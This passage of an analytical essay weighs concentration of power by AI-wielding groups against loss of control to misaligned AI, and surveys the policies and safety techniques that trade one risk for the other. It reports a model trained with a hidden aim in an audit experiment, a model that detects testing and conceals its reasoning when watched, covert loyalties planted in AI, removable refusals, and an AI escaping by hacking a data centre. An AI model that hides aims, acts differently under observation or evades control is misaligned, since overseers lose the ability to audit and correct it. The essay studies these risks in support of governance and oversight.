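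If the AI handed power to the president who ordered the coup, that would be only weak evidence that it was aligned, because a misaligned AI might also serve him until it no longer needed him. Stopping the coup would prevent both his seizure of power and any later takeover by the AI, however the two are classified.

### Where the two sides disagree

Most of these disputes seem to be about how the world works, though some are about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risks between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and find which premises clashed. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and judged 7,526 to have incompatible conclusions.

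They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. They compared how often each kind of premise caused a root disagreement with how often speakers used it:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
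| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining premises are definitions. Speakers therefore disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and less about current facts or values than their arguments suggest. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Yampolskiy thinks making AI permanently safe would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

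The two risks share premises, even when people are arguing about only one of them. LeCun's point about breakthroughs, if correct, would count against both risks, because it denies premise 2 and means that well-behaved AI systems could keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy's point would also count against the risk of concentrated control in the long run, because it implies that no ruler could keep an AI obedient forever.

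Koçak and colleagues analysed three debates in detail, none of them about concentrated control. The closest example is their analysis of jobs. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the problem will correct itself. They also disagree about values, such as whether it is acceptable to leave a change alone if it helps people on average. Arguments about concentrated control probably depend more on values than arguments about extinction do, because almost everyone opposes extinction, while some people would accept a kind and competent ruler whom nobody could remove.

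These results come from one podcast, whose guests tend to talk about science and technology, and from models that had to infer many unstated premises. Speakers left about 42% of their value judgements unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they assessed only whether the models had extracted the arguments accurately, not whether the models had correctly identified the disagreements between them.

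Yudkowsky and Soares's objection fits the general pattern because it depends on whether anyone could keep control of superhuman AI. The dispute over gradual disempowerment fits too, because it depends on whether leaders would see what was happening and manage to stop it. Evidence could in principle change people's minds about both. Malik's objection is partly about values, since someone could agree with him about what AI can do and still disagree about which harms deserve attention first.

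### Which tests the distinction passes

The two risks differ most clearly in what has to go wrong. A small group can gain control using AI that works exactly as intended, and AI can escape control even where power is widely shared. Shared causes, such as hasty deployment in armies, make both risks more likely, but either can still occur without the other.

Who ends up deciding usually distinguishes concentration of control from loss of control. The answer is clear for most coups, monopolies and runaway AI systems, but it can be impossible to find when a leader relies on advice he can't check, and it can change if he later loses control. In gradual disempowerment, it is also possible that nobody decides.

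Evidence can distinguish the two risks only in some cases. When a president openly demands AI that obeys him alone, the danger will be visible in contracts and laws without any test of the model. When the AI's loyalty is secret, the same audit might uncover either a person's plot or an AI's own aims, and investigators would need the company's records to tell which. The remaining test is whether measures to prevent one risk reduce the other, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

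## Safeguards that trade one risk for the other

Restricting advanced AI to a few closely supervised developers could make loss of control less likely, because fewer companies would be racing and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. But it would leave fewer people in charge of an extremely powerful technology. Spreading AI widely would put more people in charge of it but could make loss of control more likely.

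### The case for fewer developers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that humanity might invent a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. One example would be a biological weapon that could kill billions of people in a single malicious use. If enough people could make such a weapon, someone eventually would. Bostrom thinks general protection against these technologies would require police who can stop individuals before they act, and global governance that can stop states from putting their own interests first.

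Nick Bostrom considers extensive preventive policing and strong global governance as safeguards against a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Both would be powerful tools for a ruler. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about Bostrom's view, replies that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself. According to the commenter, Bostrom claims only that there is a reason to build such powers, and that this reason is stronger the more likely a black ball is.

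Each independent AI project arguably adds another chance of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five projects has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. Suppose also that with five projects there is a 3% chance that a small group seizes power. The chance of at least one of these disasters is then about 12%. Merging the five into a single project with a 2% chance of losing control lowers that total only if the chance of a seizure of power stays below about 10.5%. If all five projects use the same methods and would fail together, the chance of losing control is already 2%, so merging them does not reduce it.

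Proposals for a single project differ over who should run it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that it is more desirable for a coalition of democratic countries to lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the same as advanced AI) if that project might become a world government. The arrangement would be explicitly temporary. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, and countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

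The time limit is the weak point because members would have to give up control just when it had become most valuable. Their promise to do so would be hard to believe, like the one a frightened elite makes in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The promise would be more believable if no member could run the AI without the others.

Some proposals involve less centralisation. A note in Forethought's *Article Series* argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that does AI research, and should promote helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author isn't sure developers can separate the two kinds. Another note proposes that when AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

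### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that merging the West's AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it describes this as a very uncertain best guess.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation might do the same. Competition also helps safety by giving companies reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in one another's systems. A merger could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. Leaders who had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

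The effect on security is similarly unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop minor thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct, including any hidden loyalties in its AI. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. To limit this concentration, the government could let competing companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could bar the project from lobbying or investing in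 the media. But the project's leaders could drop such rules more easily than a company can escape competition.

This argument depends on separate companies acting as separate checks. If five companies all did classified work for the same president, they might amount to far fewer than five independent checks. Forethought acknowledges that a merger would add less to the concentration of power if power was going to concentrate anyway.

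### The case for dispersal

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can get powerful AI. They think such policies create single points of failure. If many services depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. A defence that relies on keeping a model secret also fails completely if the model leaks.

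The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) favours resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find weaknesses in their software. These defences work whether an attacker uses a secret model, a public one or no AI at all.

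Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions would have to keep growing. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the two see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to private ones. Officials would then have lasting authority over what companies and researchers could publish, which is itself a step towards concentrated control.

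Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate the importance of chips, since a single manufacturer makes most of the advanced ones, although controlling chips does little about models that people have already downloaded. A delay of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI were improving very fast. They concede that promoting competition, including through open releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would promote competition cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a published model, so a change of course would affect only later ones.

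In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which public and private funders would give scientists frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, so that they wouldn't have to join a large AI company to get them. He describes an Anthropic policy that could make the company's AI work less well for users who seemed to be training a competitor, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought it had the right to make that decision.

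He concedes that a commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. It could still test their claims and find errors in their safety methods, and it could best reduce both risks through this work. It would do less to stop a company with far more compute from pulling ahead. It would also need its own safeguards, because someone would have to decide who could use it and which dangerous results to withhold.

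Giving people new leverage over AI companies could also disperse power. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information negotiate jointly with AI companies over how it is used. They doubt that open models alone would spread power. Joint bargaining would let people withhold something AI companies need, even after their labour had lost its value. It would work less well if companies already had enough data or could generate their own, and it would do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

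### When better alignment helps the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find a similar conflict within alignment research. An AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work might take over if it is misaligned. But if it is aligned, the people who control it might use it to dominate everyone else, which would be much harder with an AI that didn't reliably follow their plans.

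They don't think this conflict is true by definition. Alignment has a target, meaning the people whose goals the AI should share, and that target could include everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans. The danger also depends on whether the AI follows its controllers when they change their minds. An AI with static alignment shares their present goals, while one with dynamic alignment keeps adopting their new ones. Dynamic alignment makes an AI less likely to drift out of control but more useful to a president who decides to stage a coup.

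Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several popular alignment techniques probably make misuse easier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of those people with a model that applies written principles. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest. A developer can use the same techniques to make a model more dishonest or more loyal to one person. A small amount of further training can also remove a model's refusals.

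Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with clever wording, but retraining it takes deeper access, and changing its internal activity usually requires access to its parameters. The developer's own staff, and anyone who can give them orders, are therefore best placed to misuse alignment techniques.

The conflict is sharpest over corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI after training it. This protects against mistakes in training, but it also lets whoever gains control of the AI give it new aims. An AI that resists new aims would be harder to misuse but also harder to correct. Requiring several independent institutions to approve any major change might preserve some protection against both mistakes and misuse, although it would delay urgent corrections.

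Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that two kinds of technical work could avoid much of the tradeoff. Robustness research is meant to keep an AI's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so that users can't trick it into helping with an attack. AI control research is meant to make an AI safe to use even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a more trusted system monitor it.

These exceptions are more convincing for misuse by customers than for misuse by developers. Robustness protects whatever behaviour the developer has trained, which could include loyalty to one executive. Control methods might also reassure plotters who would otherwise hesitate to use an AI they didn't trust.

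Alignment can still reduce the total risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a small group had a 6% chance of taking over and an AI had a 4% chance. A technique that halved the AI's chance would reduce the total as long as the group's chance stayed below 8%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase misuse. They place more hope in governance, such as reducing races, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. These policies seem less likely to increase one risk while reducing the other, but that depends on who runs them.

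### The calls to slow down in 2026

At the end of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause.

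Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that the industry should slow down. He said even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his plan within hours. But according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up, and Beijing called the warnings "fearmongering".

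Supporters disagree about who should set the pace. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that companies can't slow down alone, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement but would prefer companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Another signatory, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, worried that the tools might become excessive.

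In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest preparing thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they warn against creating a regulator that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

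The companies could also benefit from a slowdown. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers could save on training and sell what they already have. She adds that a slowdown would invite regulation of cheaper open-weight and Chinese competitors. The companies' warnings could still be true, but their interest in a slowdown is a good reason not to let them write the rules.

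Amodei later published a second essay on pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that it sets out five elements as a minimum for legislation and opposes a broad federal override of other AI laws. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while staying near the front of the field. He argues that it encourages others to join the race and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

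How much a slowdown concentrated control would depend on its design. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would therefore lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink. Limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

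Holding models back for extra safety testing would keep them from legislatures, journalists and universities, while the companies could go on using them. If the public now gets models two months after the companies do, six more months of testing would lengthen the delay to eight months. That could make concentrated control more likely even if the testing made loss of control less likely. A limit on compute or research avoids this problem, as long as inspectors can enforce it, because it slows the companies' own systems too.

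Verification is difficult because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect better research methods. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause". The podcast also argues that nothing will last without legislation, and discusses the "monopoly on trust" of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. If everyone relied on one evaluator, its mistakes or conflicts of interest could affect the whole industry. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend developing technology that would let governments and companies check an agreement themselves, even if they distrust one another.

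The public has had little direct part in these efforts. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, which argues that future rules will depend on what voters understand and ask for. But employees wrote the July statement, an executive wrote the September plan, and the deadlines set in December under the White House accord cover controls and audits, not the pace of development. Legislation would give voters some influence through their representatives, and courts could enforce it against companies and officials.

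### Measures that might reduce both risks

An audit for hidden aims can detect both an AI's own plans and a secret loyalty that someone gave it. Auditors question the model, look for suspicious patterns in its internal activity and search its training data. 80,000 Hours considers such audits quite tractable. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only use the model, did not. An executive hiding a secret loyalty in a model would therefore try to limit auditors' access.

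Newer models may also behave differently during an audit. 80,000 Hours reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Giving auditors better access to the model's internals might help, but it would also give them valuable secrets and great influence over which models companies could release. Using several auditors whom the company doesn't choose would reduce the danger of relying on any one.

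Developers could also train AI to follow the law instead of one person's orders. A military system might then refuse to help a president close the legislature, as a human officer might. This could also limit the AI's own misconduct, since an AI that reliably obeyed the law would not hack into a data centre to escape. Companies can train AI on similar rules, as Anthropic does with its published constitution for Claude, but this safeguard can be fragile because refusals are easy to remove. No government has yet tested this safeguard in a constitutional crisis.

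However, a ruler who controls the legislature could change the law. Someone must also decide what the AI does when a president and a court disagree about the law. Leaving the decision to the developer gives the developer power over both, while leaving it to the AI gives the AI some of the independence that people worried about loss of control want to prevent. Requiring the AI to stop and wait for a court might be safer than letting it act against the president, but stopping could also be dangerous if the AI were defending the country.

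Whistleblower protections rely on people instead of machines. Laws can bar companies from punishing employees who report a hidden loyalty or a concealed safety failure, and can give those employees a secure way to contact an outside authority. Narayanan and Kapoor include such protections among policies that would help however AI develops. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. But it focuses on mass casualties and very large damage, so it might not protect someone who reports an executive's plan to gain political power.

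Whistleblowing would become less useful once AI did most of the research, because few employees would be left to report a plot. Companies could train AI systems to report wrongdoing, but false reports could ruin innocent people, and whoever trained the systems could decide what they ignored. Keeping people in the most sensitive jobs would preserve a human check but slow the work.

Legislatures and courts could use capable AI to check what the government and companies tell them. They would need enough compute, staff who understood the systems and access to models about as good as those the executive branch uses. There is little direct evidence that this would work, although the Estonian tool that found mistakes in legislation shows that outsiders with AI can catch errors that officials miss. The plan would fail if every institution used the same supplier and that supplier's models shared a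 hidden loyalty. Using different suppliers would help, but each additional copy of a powerful model is one more that could be stolen or escape control.

Public disclosure would show outsiders which dangers a company recognises and what it is doing about them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents from 200 large listed companies to see how much they disclose now. The sample was the 100 largest in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. None of the 200 acknowledged AI's tendency to centralise power, which experts in the researchers' earlier survey had ranked among the most severe risks. Forty-one of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could discriminate, and 32 acknowledged no AI risks.

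Saeri and colleagues measured public acknowledgement in early 2026, not action, so some companies may be addressing the concentration of power without mentioning it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but rarely said which risk it addressed. The study left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly listed, though both have published principles that mention concentrated power. Still, investors and regulators can't easily question large listed companies about a risk that none of them mentions.

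Companies tend to report dangers to their own finances and neglect costs that fall on the public. A company that gained concentrated control could even see it as commercial success, so companies are unlikely to disclose much voluntarily. Mandatory reporting may work better. Saeri and colleagues cite evidence that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Power is harder to measure than emissions, but companies could report which public services depend on their AI, how far their private models are ahead of their public ones, and who can change the models' instructions. They would have to report some details to regulators confidentially, because publishing them could help attackers. But the more a company reported only in private, the more the public would have to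 trust the regulator.
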